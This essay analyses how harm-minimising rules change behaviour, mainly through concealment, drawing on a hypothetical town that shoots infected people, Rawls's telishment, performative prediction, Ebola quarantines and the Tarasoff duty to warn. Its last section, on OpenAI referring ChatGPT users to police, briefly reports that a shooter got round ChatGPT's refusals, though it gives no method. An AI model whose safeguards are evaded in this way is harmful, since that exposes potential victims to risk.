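| Effect | Direction | Size | Include it? |
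|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of the people shot | Against shooting | Known | Yes |
| Later infections, if nobody hides | For shooting | A formula gives the average | Yes |
| Infections spread by people who hide | Against shooting | A wide range | Yes |
| People avoiding doctors for years afterwards | Against shooting | Depends on how long the damage to trust lasts | Yes, if there is evidence for a range |
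| The town's politics in fifty years | Disputed | Unknown | No |
| Which people are born later | None | Unknown | No |

The rule-writer can use a range as a rough estimate of size, as long as she checks both ends. In the infection list example, suppose the extra deaths could be anywhere from 3 to 8 a year. Over thirty years that is 84 to 224 deaths, and even the low end is more than the 40 lives saved. If the less harmful option were different at each end of the range, she would need better evidence to choose between them.

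*The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, an essay from August 2026, defends a similar stopping point. It argues that we should base decisions only on consequences we have some idea about, because the others cannot give us a reason to choose one option over another. Unlike discounting, this approach doesn't treat distant people as less important, and it includes any effect on them as soon as we can estimate it.

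DiGiovanni objects that we could divide up the effects in many ways. Someone could single out one remote possibility, such as a wonderful future that bednets make slightly less likely, and claim to be clueless about everything else. The essay answers that nobody can give that possibility a meaningful probability, so it is beyond the horizon too. Requiring an estimate of an effect's rough size as well as its direction rules it out for the same reason. It also helps to ask anyone who proposes a remote effect in favour of one option to look equally hard for remote effects that favour the other.

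A time frame that ends where effects can no longer be estimated may leave out the largest ones. The option a rule-writer selects is then the least harmful only as far as anyone can tell. The test also favours options whose benefits are easy to measure. If shooting people made the police more willing to kill in other situations, that effect would clearly be harmful, but it would not count towards the total until somebody could estimate its size. Officials can at least list such effects beside the total and look for evidence about them.

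They can also allow for surprises without knowing what they will be. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models a person who knows she is unaware of some possibilities. She estimates how likely each act is to lead to something she couldn't have foreseen, and how good or bad that would be on average.

In the town, isolation led to 42 deaths and shooting to 30 if nobody hid. Suppose isolation has a 1% chance of a result nobody foresaw, and shooting has a 5% chance because no town has tried it. If such a result means D deaths in total, the expected deaths are 0.99 × 42 + 0.01 × D for isolation and 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × D for shooting. Isolation is less harmful if D is more than about 330. The two percentages are guesses, and DiGiovanni would probably call them arbitrary, but leaving surprises out amounts to guessing that both are zero.

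## Deciding whether to judge the act or the policy

A harm-minimising rule can rank single acts or the policies they belong to, and the two rankings can disagree. An act can lead to less harm than its alternative on every occasion, even though a policy of doing it leads to more harm, because a policy can change what people expect when a single act may hardly do so.

### Telishment

In 1947 the philosopher E. F. Carritt argued that utilitarians would have to approve of hanging an innocent man. If a very cruel crime has become common and the police can't catch anyone, one hanging might deter the real criminals, as long as everybody believes the man is guilty. John Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, replied that Carritt had left out who would have the authority to order the hanging. The rules of the institution must state who has that authority and when they may use it.

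Rawls imagined an institution called telishment. Senior judges, after consulting the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of legislators, may arrange for a court to condemn an innocent man if they think this is best for society, but only during a wave of crimes like the one they charge him with.

In Carritt's example, hanging an innocent man deters crime because the public believes the verdict. Once citizens know that telishment exists, and that officials may therefore punish innocent people for the public good, they can't tell whether a convicted man is guilty or whether to feel sorry for him, and they wonder whether they will be next. Outsiders can't easily check that the officials are keeping to the rules, because the officials' job is to deceive them.

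Telishment also weakens deterrence. Rawls compares punishment to a price system, which stops working if prices change at random and buyers learn them only after agreeing to buy. In an invented example, 30% of burglars go to prison and nobody else does, so burglary raises a person's risk of prison by 30 percentage points. If officials also imprison 5% of non-burglars, burglary raises the risk by only 25 points.

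Rawls concludes that a utilitarian justification of telishment is "most unlikely", but this is a forecast for which he gives no figures. If officials telished one person in ten million, the effect on the expected penalty for crime would be tiny, and the case against telishment would depend mostly on how much less people believed verdicts.

His distinction between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it doesn't depend on the forecast. If a boy asks why a certain man is in jail, his father answers that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, his father answers that it protects everyone else. A judge considers what the man did, while a legislator considers what the law will lead to. On this view, officials should add up harms when they design the institution, then apply its rules without adding them up again for each prisoner.

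### The population a rule produces

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), the machine learning researchers Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues precisely stated the problem of predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default.

Let θ (theta) stand for a rule, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the harm that results when officials apply it to a person z. If D is the population as it is now, the obvious method is to choose the θ that minimises

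average of ℓ(z; θ) over people z drawn from D

But people change what they do in response to the rule. If D(θ) is the population that exists once θ is in force, officials should instead minimise

average of ℓ(z; θ) over people z drawn from D(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues call this second average the performative risk. Suppose that in the town from the pandemic example, 80% of infected people report themselves if the hospital isolates them and 70% do if the police shoot them.

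| Policy | Deaths if 80% report | Deaths if 70% report |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 42 | about 7,400 |
| Shooting | 30 | 113 |

(The figure of 7,400 assumes that the outbreak doesn't die out by chance.) Shooting leads to fewer deaths at either level of reporting. But only two of the four results can happen: 42 deaths under isolation and 113 under shooting. Isolation is the better policy, although shooting looks better to anyone who treats the level of reporting as fixed.

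A single officer can make the same mistake. Suppose the police have been shooting people for some time, 70% still report, and one more shooting won't change what anybody expects. R is then 0.925, so each new infection leads to about 13 in total. If the officer sends the man in front of him to hospital, the man will eventually cause 0.225 × 13.3 = 3 infections, and just over 2.5 of those people will die, including the ones the police shoot. Shooting him adds only 0.5 expected deaths. The officer should therefore shoot him, and the next officer will reach the same conclusion, and together they keep up a policy that kills more people than isolation would.

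Looking at the results afterwards may not reveal the mistake. Perdomo and colleagues call a rule performatively stable if it is the best one for the population it produces. Shooting is stable here, because an official who studies the town while 70% are reporting will find that shooting still does better than isolation. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares such rules to opinions in an echo chamber, which sound right to everyone inside it.

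If shooting reduced reporting to 40%, neither policy would be stable. At that level, isolation would lead to about 34,300 deaths and shooting to 44,900, so the official would go back to isolation. Reporting would then return to 80%, and shooting would look better again. (This follows Perdomo and colleagues in assuming that the same rule always produces the same population. People who have hidden from the police may not come back so quickly.)

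A stable rule can even be the worst one available. Miller and colleagues prove this with a short formula that can describe an isolation ward. Suppose the hospital opens a share θ of the ward's beds, and z measures how many infected people are willing to come. The open beds cause harm of θ² by taking nurses away from other patients, and they prevent harm of θz. More people come when more beds are open, so let z = 1.5θ. With every bed open, θ = 1 and the net harm is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the ward prevents more harm than it causes.

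Each year, the manager chooses the number of beds that would have been best for last year's demand. With these numbers, that is always three quarters of the beds he had open, so he closes a quarter. Fewer people come, and the following year he closes a quarter of the rest. The total rises towards zero, the worst possible result, although each decision was correct for the patients he had. Miller and colleagues conclude that decision-makers have to anticipate reactions instead of repeatedly readjusting. In one of their methods, they first estimate how the population responds to different rules, then use that estimate to choose a rule.

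Minimising harm over D(θ) has its own risk, because a rule can score well by changing people instead of serving them. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of forecasting a biased coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast. Without a forecast, the coin would land heads 70% of the time, and that figure rises by 1 point for every 10 points the forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 72.2% would be accurate, but a forecast of 75% has the smallest average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Similarly, a health department that counted only recorded deaths could improve its score by frightening families out of recording them.

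### Promises that officials will want to break

Suppose the town announces that it will isolate everyone who reports an infection and shoot nobody. A man believes this and goes to the hospital. Over the whole chain of infection, isolating him leads to 0.94 further deaths, while shooting him adds 0.5. The promise was the best plan when the town made it, but once the man has relied on it, an official who minimises harm from that moment on should break it. Other infected people can work this out too, and will stay at home.

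Economists call this time inconsistency, and the classic paper on it is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The committee for the Nobel Prize in economics (2004) said their key insight was that many policy decisions, such as those on taxes and monetary policy, have this problem. The problem doesn't require a wicked government. Stokey points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (2003) that complaints about a greedy despot are easy to explain, but that Kydland and Prescott found the problem even in a society of identical households.

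Helping people can also be time-inconsistent. In an example from the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, a river that seldom floods sweeps away people's homes. After the flood, helping the victims is clearly desirable. Because governments have helped before, the public doesn't believe an announcement that there will be no help next time, and more people may build beside the river. A binding rule against helping would make the announcement believable but leave innocent victims with nothing.

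The town could make its promise believable by giving up the power to break it, for instance with a law that keeps patients' names from the police. Rawls thinks ordinary promises have a similar purpose, because people who promise give up the right to do whatever looks best later so that others can plan. If someone's only explanation for breaking a promise was that doing so was best on the whole, Rawls would wonder whether that person understood what promising means. He does allow the defence that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences, but this is much narrower than permission to reconsider every promise by asking what would be best.

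### Putting precedent into the sum

An act consequentialist can reply that this doesn't require judging policies, because any hiding that a shooting causes already counts among the consequences of that one act.

In the town, shooting the man instead of isolating him saves about 0.44 lives if nobody finds out. If news of the shooting reduces reporting from 80% to 79% while everyone else goes into isolation, expected deaths rise from 42 to 50. The shooting does more harm than good if even one infected person in 1,600 stays at home because of it. An act consequentialist who counts precedent would therefore almost certainly refuse to shoot.

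It works less well where people already expect the worst, as in the town where one more shooting changes nothing. But an act consequentialist can still escape from that situation, because the police chief's order to stop all shootings is itself an act and changes what people expect. An individual officer can't change the policy alone unless other people notice his refusal and copy it.

The philosopher W. D. Ross, whom Rawls discusses, raised a different objection. Suppose a son promises his dying father to handle the estate in a certain way, and nobody else ever learns of it. Breaking this promise can't damage the practice of promising, yet most people think the son must keep it. If they are right, the effect on other people's trust can't be the whole reason for keeping promises.

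The 2011 essay *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* tries to solve the problem by changing how people decide. It recommends asking what would happen if everyone at least as smart as you deduced that you would do this whenever you were in this situation. The idea comes from timeless decision theory, in which people choose as if they were determining all the effects of their way of deciding, including what others will predict from it. Someone who decides this way would keep the town's promise even after the man had arrived at the hospital, because the man would have come only if he could predict that the promise would be kept.

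A commenter on the essay gives an example from social work. A gay man who works with gay clients sometimes sees a friend leave a club with a client he knows is HIV-positive. He says nothing, because people would not get tested if they thought that professionals broke confidentiality, even to save lives.

The advice is sound to the extent that others can predict the decision. A social worker's clients know the code of his profession, and a town's residents can see what their police have done before. But hardly anyone can deduce how a particular police chief reasons in private, so the question about clever observers concerns a reaction that won't happen. Most officials would do better to ask what people will actually come to expect, and from what evidence.

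### Hare, Hooker and second-order consequentialism

The philosopher R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple general principles that they can remember and use quickly. At the critical level, they work out consequences, either to choose the principles or to decide a case that the principles can't handle. Everyone is partly like Hare's imagined "archangel", who has unlimited knowledge and no bias and can think critically about everything, and partly like his "prole", who can only follow principles.

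On Hare's view, critical thinking is appropriate when principles conflict, or when a case is so unusual that the principles may not fit it. A deadly epidemic is certainly unusual, so the police would be permitted to calculate just when they were most frightened and hurried. A police force could avoid this problem by doing its critical thinking beforehand and writing the results into its orders.

David McNaughton objects that people can't keep the two levels of moral thinking separate, since someone who regards a principle as merely useful will feel less bound by it. Hare answered that he did his own moral thinking this way, but one philosopher's report about himself is little evidence that a police force could do the same.

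Hare still judged whether an act is right by its own consequences, whereas rule consequentialists judge it by the best set of rules and so have to specify what makes a set best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours the rules whose acceptance by the overwhelming majority of each new generation, perhaps 90%, would have the greatest expected value. If the test assumed that everybody accepted and obeyed the rules, there would be no reason to include rules about punishment. A town that made the same assumption would have no plan for infected people who hide. The 90% figure is somewhat arbitrary, and the result also depends on what the other 10% believe.

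The burden of teaching the rules counts too. In the encyclopedia's example, a simple code is worth n once people have accepted it, and a more demanding one is worth n + 5. If teaching reduces the value of the simple code by 1 and the demanding one by 7, the simple code is better, with a net value of n − 1 against n − 2. Where two codes have the same expected value, rule consequentialists should prefer the one closer to existing morality, because social changes often have unexpected bad effects.

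Nilekani (2022), in *Second order consequentialism*, argues that we should adopt whichever moral principles would have the best consequences if we adopted them. ("Second order" here refers to a theory for choosing moral theories, not to second-order effects.) This is close to Hooker's view, but Nilekani doesn't assume that the best principles will be rules, or that one theory should cover everything. We might need one theory for strangers and another for friends, or a different one when huge numbers of lives are at stake. A town could therefore have special principles for epidemics. But people would learn when those principles took effect, and if the principles permitted shooting, an announcement that an epidemic had begun would give people a reason to hide.

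Nilekani applies the same test to blame, and recommends the standards that would have the best consequences if people adopted them. For example, blaming everyone who hides an infection might encourage some people to come forward early, but it would also give those who had already hidden one for a week a reason to keep hiding it.

### Collapse or rule worship

The standard objection to rule consequentialism is a dilemma. *On Good People* (Jenkins, 2014) illustrates it with a case where breaking a promise would clearly do more good than keeping it. If rule consequentialists permit breaking the promise, they seem to need an exception for every such case, and their theory then collapses into act consequentialism. If they forbid it, they engage in what J. J. C. Smart called rule worship, knowingly accepting a worse result for the sake of rules that were supposed to produce good ones.

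Hooker and other rule consequentialists deny that their theory collapses. They rank rules by the effects of people learning and accepting them, as well as obeying them. A rule such as "don't steal, except when it would do more good" lets people persuade themselves that the exception applies, and it makes everyone less confident that their property is safe. A long list of exceptions is also hard to teach. The best rules therefore contain few exceptions, even though people who follow them will sometimes do less good than they could have.

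The town's rule could be "isolate everyone who reports, except when shooting would save lives". Each correct use of the exception saves about 0.44 lives, which is far too little to offset even a small fall in reporting once the public has read the rule.

The charge of rule worship needs a different answer, because it concerns people who obey a rule even when they know that breaking it would be better. Critics call them incoherent because they seem to act against their own overriding aim of doing the most good. Hooker replies that rule consequentialists don't need that aim. They may accept the theory because it fits their moral convictions and gives those convictions an impartial justification. In *Rule-consequentialism and Internal Consistency*, Hooker (2007) adds that a standing commitment to doing good for others differs from an overarching commitment to maximising the good. He was answering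 Card (2007), who argues in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* that Hooker has not escaped the dilemma. Jenkins thinks Hooker's book *Ideal Code, Real World* settled the matter, and Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, agrees that Hooker's answer defeats the most common forms of the objection.

Hooker's answer doesn't much help someone who starts from a harm-minimising rule, because minimising harm is their overriding aim. They need to argue that officials who keep the power to make exceptions cause more harm than officials who give it up. Time inconsistency supports this argument wherever people can foresee the exceptions. It doesn't support keeping the rule in a case that nobody could foresee or find out about. Someone who still thinks the rule should hold there must have some reason besides harm.

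### Savulescu's Epidemic

Judging policies instead of acts doesn't always rule out killing innocent people. Julian Savulescu described a counterexample on the blog Practical Ethics (2013). A disease will eventually infect everyone and make them unconscious. One person in six recovers, and the other five die. On the second day, while patients are still unconscious, doctors can test who will recover. Draining one such person's blood kills him but provides enough antibodies to save five others.

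| Policy | Who survives | Each person's chance beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | The one in six who are naturally immune | 1/6 |
| Extraction | The five in six who are not | 5/6 |

In a world of six billion people, Inaction leaves one billion alive and Extraction leaves five billion. Savulescu would vote for Extraction, and argues that anyone who didn't know whether they were immune should do the same. *Savulescu's Epidemic* (2013) explains why this case is simpler than that of the surgeon who kills a patient for his organs. Everyone is affected at once and the situation arises only once, so nobody needs to worry that people will become afraid of doctors.

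Commenters on both blogs objected that people should choose for themselves. Those who wanted to join could accept the risk of giving their blood in exchange for the chance of receiving antibodies, and everyone else could take their one-in-six chance. *Savulescu's Epidemic* agrees that this would be more comfortable, but argues that if there were no time to ask, officials should enforce the policy that everyone had reason to want. Another commenter asked whether that would still hold if 90% of people had already refused, a case in which a rule that counts only deaths would still favour Extraction.

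Savulescu goes further and concludes that killing one innocent person to save five is always permissible, at least for consequentialists and contractualists. That doesn't follow, because the patients in Epidemic are unconscious and the disease never returns, so his example excludes the reactions that make a policy of killing harmful elsewhere. One commenter would accept Extraction for six billion people but not for six. Others pointed out that if the disease did come back, everyone with natural immunity would be dead.

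Epidemic also differs from the town in what people gain by hiding. An infected man in the town has a 50% chance of surviving if he hides, and none if he reports himself, because the police shoot everyone who does. Under Extraction, somebody who avoided the doctors would reduce his chance of surviving from 5/6 to 1/6, so he has every reason to come forward as long as he doesn't know whether he is immune.

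A commenter on *Savulescu's Epidemic* described a version in which patients stay awake for three days, and specified that they don't learn their results. That detail is essential because anyone who found out he was immune would be certain to live if he escaped and certain to die if he stayed.

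## Estimating concealment

If the police may shoot anyone who reports an infection, some infected people will stay at home. A rule-writer needs a rough estimate of how many, because in the town from the pandemic example, shooting lost its advantage over isolation when reporting fell from 80% to 76%. She can start with these questions.

1. Whom does the rule target? People who fear that officials will mistake them for targets belong here too. A man with an ordinary cough may hide from police who shoot the infected.
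2. What can they hide, and for how long? An infection without symptoms is easy to hide, and a rash on the face is not.
3. What does hiding cost them? They may lose treatment, and someone may find them and punish them.
4. What does disclosure cost them? Their decision depends on what they believe officials will do, which may be worse than what officials intend.
5. How much does the rule depend on disclosure? A border guard can see somebody wading across a river, but a hospital mostly treats people who come to it.

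### When hiding pays

Someone who considers only his own interests will hide if the expected penalty for disclosing is greater than the cost of hiding:

d × D > T + s × F

Here d is the chance that disclosing leads to the penalty, and D is how bad the penalty is. T is what he gives up by hiding, such as treatment, s is the chance that someone finds him anyway, and F is what he then suffers. All of these are his own estimates.

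Suppose hospital care reduces the infected man's chance of dying from 50% to 40%, so T is 0.1. The police shoot some of the patients who report, and each patient they shoot loses the 60% chance of surviving that the hospital would have given him, so D is 0.6. If nobody searches for people in hiding, the infected man will hide when d × 0.6 is more than 0.1, that is, when he thinks the chance of being shot is above one in six.

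The police could also search for people who hide, and shoot them. If they find one in five, hiding lowers the man's chance of living by another 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and he will then accept up to a one in three chance of being shot at the hospital. But a threat against people who hide only works if reporting is clearly safer. If the police shoot everybody who reports, searching can't make him report, because hiding always leaves him some chance of living.

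People also differ in how likely they think they are to be shot. The table describes 100 infected people, each of whom will hide if he thinks his risk is above one in six.

| Number of people | Risk they expect | Risk they expect after a rumour doubles it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 10% |
| 25 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% |

At first 15 of them hide. After the rumour 40 do, although the police have changed nothing. The average expected risk is 10% before the rumour and 20% after it, so an estimate based on the average person would have predicted that nobody hides at first and that everybody hides afterwards.

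The rule-writer still has to estimate how much harm the hiding does. Suppose that officials can find 700 of 1,000 infected people only if those people come forward, that the rule makes 10% of the 700 hide, and that each disclosure would have prevented half a death on average. The hiding then causes 700 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 35 deaths. If officials would have done nothing useful with the information, the 0.5 becomes zero and the hiding does no harm.

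The inequality assumes that people are selfish and calculating. Some will come forward to protect their families even though doing so is worse for them, and others will hide out of shame even though treatment would help them. The inequality is good for predicting which rules will cause the most hiding, but much less good for predicting the exact share of people who will hide.

### Strategic classification

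Computer scientists study a closely related problem called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on some information about them. Contestant, who knows the rule, can then change that information at some loss to himself. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he makes a change that gets him accepted only if he loses less than 2 by making it. Jury wants to sort people correctly by what they were like before they changed anything.

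Their opening example is a finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. In an invented version, the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.02. If the school requires 101 books, a family with only 2 will buy the other 99, because they cost 1.98, slightly less than a place is worth to the family. If it requires 200, only families that already had more than 100 will find it worthwhile to buy the rest, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted. But a family with 150 books has to buy 50 more, even though the school already wanted its children.

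Whether moving the threshold works depends on what it costs people to change. Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can get as close as it likes to the best possible accuracy when costs are "separable", meaning roughly that the cost of a change is the value of where a person ends up minus the value of where they started. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little. They doubt that keeping a rule secret is a lasting solution, since the rule may leak and outsiders can often work it out from its decisions.

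Hiding an infection is harder to correct for than buying books, because the school still sees every applicant and can adjust for the books they have bought, while a hospital never sees the man who stays at home. A stricter test at the door will not find him, so the hospital has to make coming forward less burdensome or hiding more so.

### Shooting people to stop an epidemic

North Korea's border policy during the COVID-19 pandemic is the closest real case to shooting people to stop a disease. On 25 August 2020, its Ministry of Social Security put up notices near the Chinese border announcing a buffer zone one to two kilometres wide, where guards would shoot people and livestock on sight. Ishimaru (2020) describes a copy that a reporting partner of the news agency ASIAPRESS took down and photographed. Human Rights Watch's *North Korea's Unlawful 'Shoot on Sight' Orders* (2020) also includes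 a translated police order for guards to shoot "without prior notice" people they saw on the North Korean side of the border rivers. On 22 September, the navy shot dead a South Korean fisheries official near the western sea border, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

The shoot-on-sight order seems to have kept people away from the border. Human Rights Watch found that the order, new fences and guard posts, and trade restrictions together stopped almost all movement of people and goods between North Korea and the outside world. Human Rights Watch (2024) judged that this closure worsened an already grave humanitarian situation. The order was still in force in 2026.

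But guards shot people they could see, for where they were, whether or not they were infected. The policy didn't depend on anyone reporting an illness, so its success in emptying the border doesn't show whether infected people would report themselves to officials who might shoot them. The country's health figures don't show this either. Amnesty International notes that the government reported no COVID-19 cases in 2020, but it could have reported the same figure if there was no infection, if doctors had no tests, if sick people hid, or if it concealed what it knew. In July 2020 the authorities locked down the city of Kaesong for three weeks because they suspected that one man returning from South Korea was infected, and he turned out not to be. Anyone who crossed the border after that had good reason to keep a fever secret, but nobody outside the country could count how many did.

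Liberia, where the force was less extreme, provides better evidence about hiding. In August 2014, during the West African Ebola epidemic, the government quarantined all of West Point, a poor, crowded neighbourhood in the capital, Monrovia, and sent in soldiers when residents protested. *Social Consequences of Ebola Containment Measures in Liberia*, which draws on group discussions with local people, reports that many people were injured and one died in the clashes. "What were we supposed to do? Keep the dead inside?" asked a student who lived there.

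People in West Point were afraid to report symptoms and preferred to let family and friends care for them, which spread the disease, according to *Ebola, quarantine, and the need for a new ethical framework*. Residents also bribed soldiers to let them out. The inequality predicts both kinds of evasion, because a family that reported a patient could expect little medical help and much rough treatment. The government ended the quarantine after ten days.

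It is uncertain how much of the hiding the soldiers caused. A crowd had attacked the neighbourhood's screening centre a few days before the quarantine began, because people believed the government was bringing sick outsiders there, so some of the distrust predated the quarantine. Nobody counted hidden cases before and after the quarantine, or in a similar neighbourhood without soldiers. *Historical Parallels, Ebola Virus Disease and Cholera* attributes concealed cases and unnamed contacts across Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea to distrust and violence, but much of the violence it describes came from residents. In Macenta, Guinea, for example, young people attacked an Ebola clinic that had been open for a week, and some claimed the disease didn't exist.

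In August 2014, Sierra Leone tried to deter hiding by passing a law under which anyone who hid an Ebola patient could go to prison for up to two years. In the inequality, this raised F. But D was already high, because officials were taking the sick by force to holding centres that often lacked basic supplies, as *‘When Ebola enters a home, a family, a community’* describes. Two months later, Sierra Leone was reporting more than 400 new suspected cases a week. That doesn't prove that the law failed, because cases might have risen faster without it, and more reports can mean that fewer people are hiding.

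Officials can also reduce what people lose by disclosing. When Ebola spread in Mawah, a Liberian village of about 800 people, in September 2014, a district task force explained the disease to the village's leaders and asked for their cooperation before the community quarantine began. *Community Quarantine to Interrupt Ebola Virus Transmission* (Nyenswah, Blackley and colleagues, 2015) presents the quarantine as a way to stop transmission. Mawah is a useful contrast with West Point, but leaders who know everyone in a village can secure a kind of cooperation that may be impossible among tens of thousands of people in a city.

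### Killing infected animals

Governments apply the rule literally to livestock. In 2001, British officials killed more than six million animals to stop foot-and-mouth disease, many of them healthy animals on farms near an infected one. A farmer is usually the first to notice an infection in his animals and can hide it, so many governments pay farmers for the animals officials kill.

In an invented example, a farmer has 10,000 chickens worth $5 each and suspects they have bird flu. If he tells nobody, he expects to sell 4,000 of them for $20,000 before the rest die. He also faces a 10% chance of a $50,000 fine, so hiding is worth $15,000 to him. If he reports, officials will kill the whole flock and stop him restocking for a while, which costs him an extra $10,000. He will report only if they pay him more than $25,000, which is half the value of the flock. If the fine were certain, he would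 report for nothing, because hiding would then lose him $30,000. The payment he needs therefore depends on how well officials can find sick birds without him.

Payments can also be too generous, because paying more than the birds are worth would give some farmers a reason to let the disease in. In *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard Is Followed by Adverse Selection* (2009), Gramig, Horan and Wolf point out that farmers have private knowledge of how careful they were before an outbreak and whether their animals are now sick. Raising a single payment to encourage honesty can therefore weaken the incentive to take care. The United States pays for birds that officials order killed but not for birds that the flu has already killed. Farmers who delay reporting lose money each day as more birds die, so the rule rewards quick reporting without raising the payment per bird.

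Some evidence suggests that farmers respond to compensation. Kuchler and Hamm (2000), in *Animal Disease Incidence and Indemnity Eradication Programs*, studied the long American campaign against scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, during which the government's payments changed relative to market prices. More cases came to light when the payments were relatively generous. This is better evidence than an account of one outbreak because the same programme ran under different incentives. We still can't fully tell from it whether farmers stopped hiding sick sheep or began to look harder for them, though officials would welcome either change.

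No payment could persuade the infected man to report himself if he would be shot, but payment can work under milder rules. For example, a hospital that isolates people could pay their wages while they are there, which would lower D in the same way as paying for chickens.

### Therapists who must warn

In 1969, a patient at a University of California clinic killed a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, after telling his therapist he meant to do so. The clinicians had tried to persuade him to continue therapy, notified the police and tried to commit him to hospital. *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* stresses that they had not warned her. Her parents sued, and in 1974 California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists had a duty to warn people their patients foreseeably endangered. In 1976 it replaced this with a duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. According to *Status of the Psychiatric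 Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, a therapist could meet this duty by warning the victim, hospitalising the patient or notifying the authorities, depending on the facts.

Warning looks like the less harmful choice if one counts only immediate harm, because it violates a patient's privacy but may save a life. The predicted second-order effect is that violent people will avoid therapy, or keep quiet during it, and that some will then kill people whom treatment would have saved.

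Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested this with American homicide rates. States adopted duties to warn at different times, and some made warning mandatory while others only permitted it. Edwards used a fixed-effects model, which compares each state with itself over time and so removes any lasting differences between states. After states made warning mandatory, their homicide rates rose by 0.4, or 5%. Since homicide rates are normally given per 100,000 people, that would be 40 extra deaths a year in a state of 10 million, on top of about 800.

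An earlier version in Edwards's thesis, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, also estimated the effect on killings in which the killer and victim knew each other. This is a sensible check, because patients in therapy usually threaten people they know. Edwards reports that the main result held under changes to the model and in falsification tests, in which a researcher looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

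However, Edwards measured deaths, not what patients did. Violent people might have avoided therapy, or gone and said nothing about violence. Therapists might also have stopped asking about it, or turned away patients who posed a legal risk. All of these are second-order effects of the duty, but only the first two involve patients hiding. The timing of the laws is another difficulty. Homicide rose and fell sharply in American cities in the 1980s and 1990s, partly because of the drug trade and at different times in different places. If states tended to pass these laws when killings were already rising, a fixed-effects model could mistake that rise for an effect of the law.

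The estimate also seems high. Suppose therapy would prevent half of the killings committed by people who avoid it. To account for 40 extra deaths, those people would have to commit 80 of the state's 840 homicides, nearly one in ten. That is possible, but it is a large share for people who would have gone to therapy under one law and stayed away under another. If warnings also save some victims, as the law intends, the number would have to be even higher. Edwards's result is a good reason to take the effect seriously, but a weak basis for using 5% in a calculation.

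### Chatbot companies and the police

People now tell chatbots some things they once told only a therapist. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that its systems send ChatGPT conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who can report the user to the police if they find an imminent threat. The dispute that followed has mostly been about whether the company reports too few people.

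On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, five of them students at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the previous summer for discussing gun violence. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that some of OpenAI's safety staff wanted to alert the police after the ban, but the company decided against it. The shooter later used a second account. The magazine Mother Jones reported that this account contained long violent fantasies and that the shooter had found ways round ChatGPT's refusals. OpenAI has not answered the magazine's question about whether its systems ever flagged that account.

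The shooter learned from the ban that OpenAI had noticed, but the ban involved no one who could intervene. Being banned is a much smaller penalty than being reported, but it can still lead people to hide what they are doing, and opening another account is easy. OpenAI now says it would refer the first account to the police if it found it today. British Columbia has sued the company in California, and its attorney general complained that OpenAI would not share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

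Under the policy in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time. It made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. One news report it linked to as support concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received the man's questions without ChatGPT's answers.

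Nobody appears to have measured whether users disclose less because of the policy. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) found that a third of chatbot users tell chatbots things they keep from other people. That suggests users make disclosures the policy could deter, but it isn't evidence that reporting has changed anyone's behaviour, and DuckDuckGo sells privacy products. Referral counts can't show whether users disclose less either, because a fall could mean that fewer people are planning violence or that more of them are hiding it. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. It could include how often users mention violent thoughts in the weeks before and after a widely publicised referral, compared with how often they mention something equally private that the company never reports.

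The chance of a referral is tiny for an average user, since hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. It is much higher for someone who describes a plan to kill, but he can hide the plan by not typing it. He loses very little by keeping quiet, whereas a patient who avoids therapy loses treatment. The inequality therefore tentatively predicts a good deal of concealment among people with serious plans who have heard of the policy.

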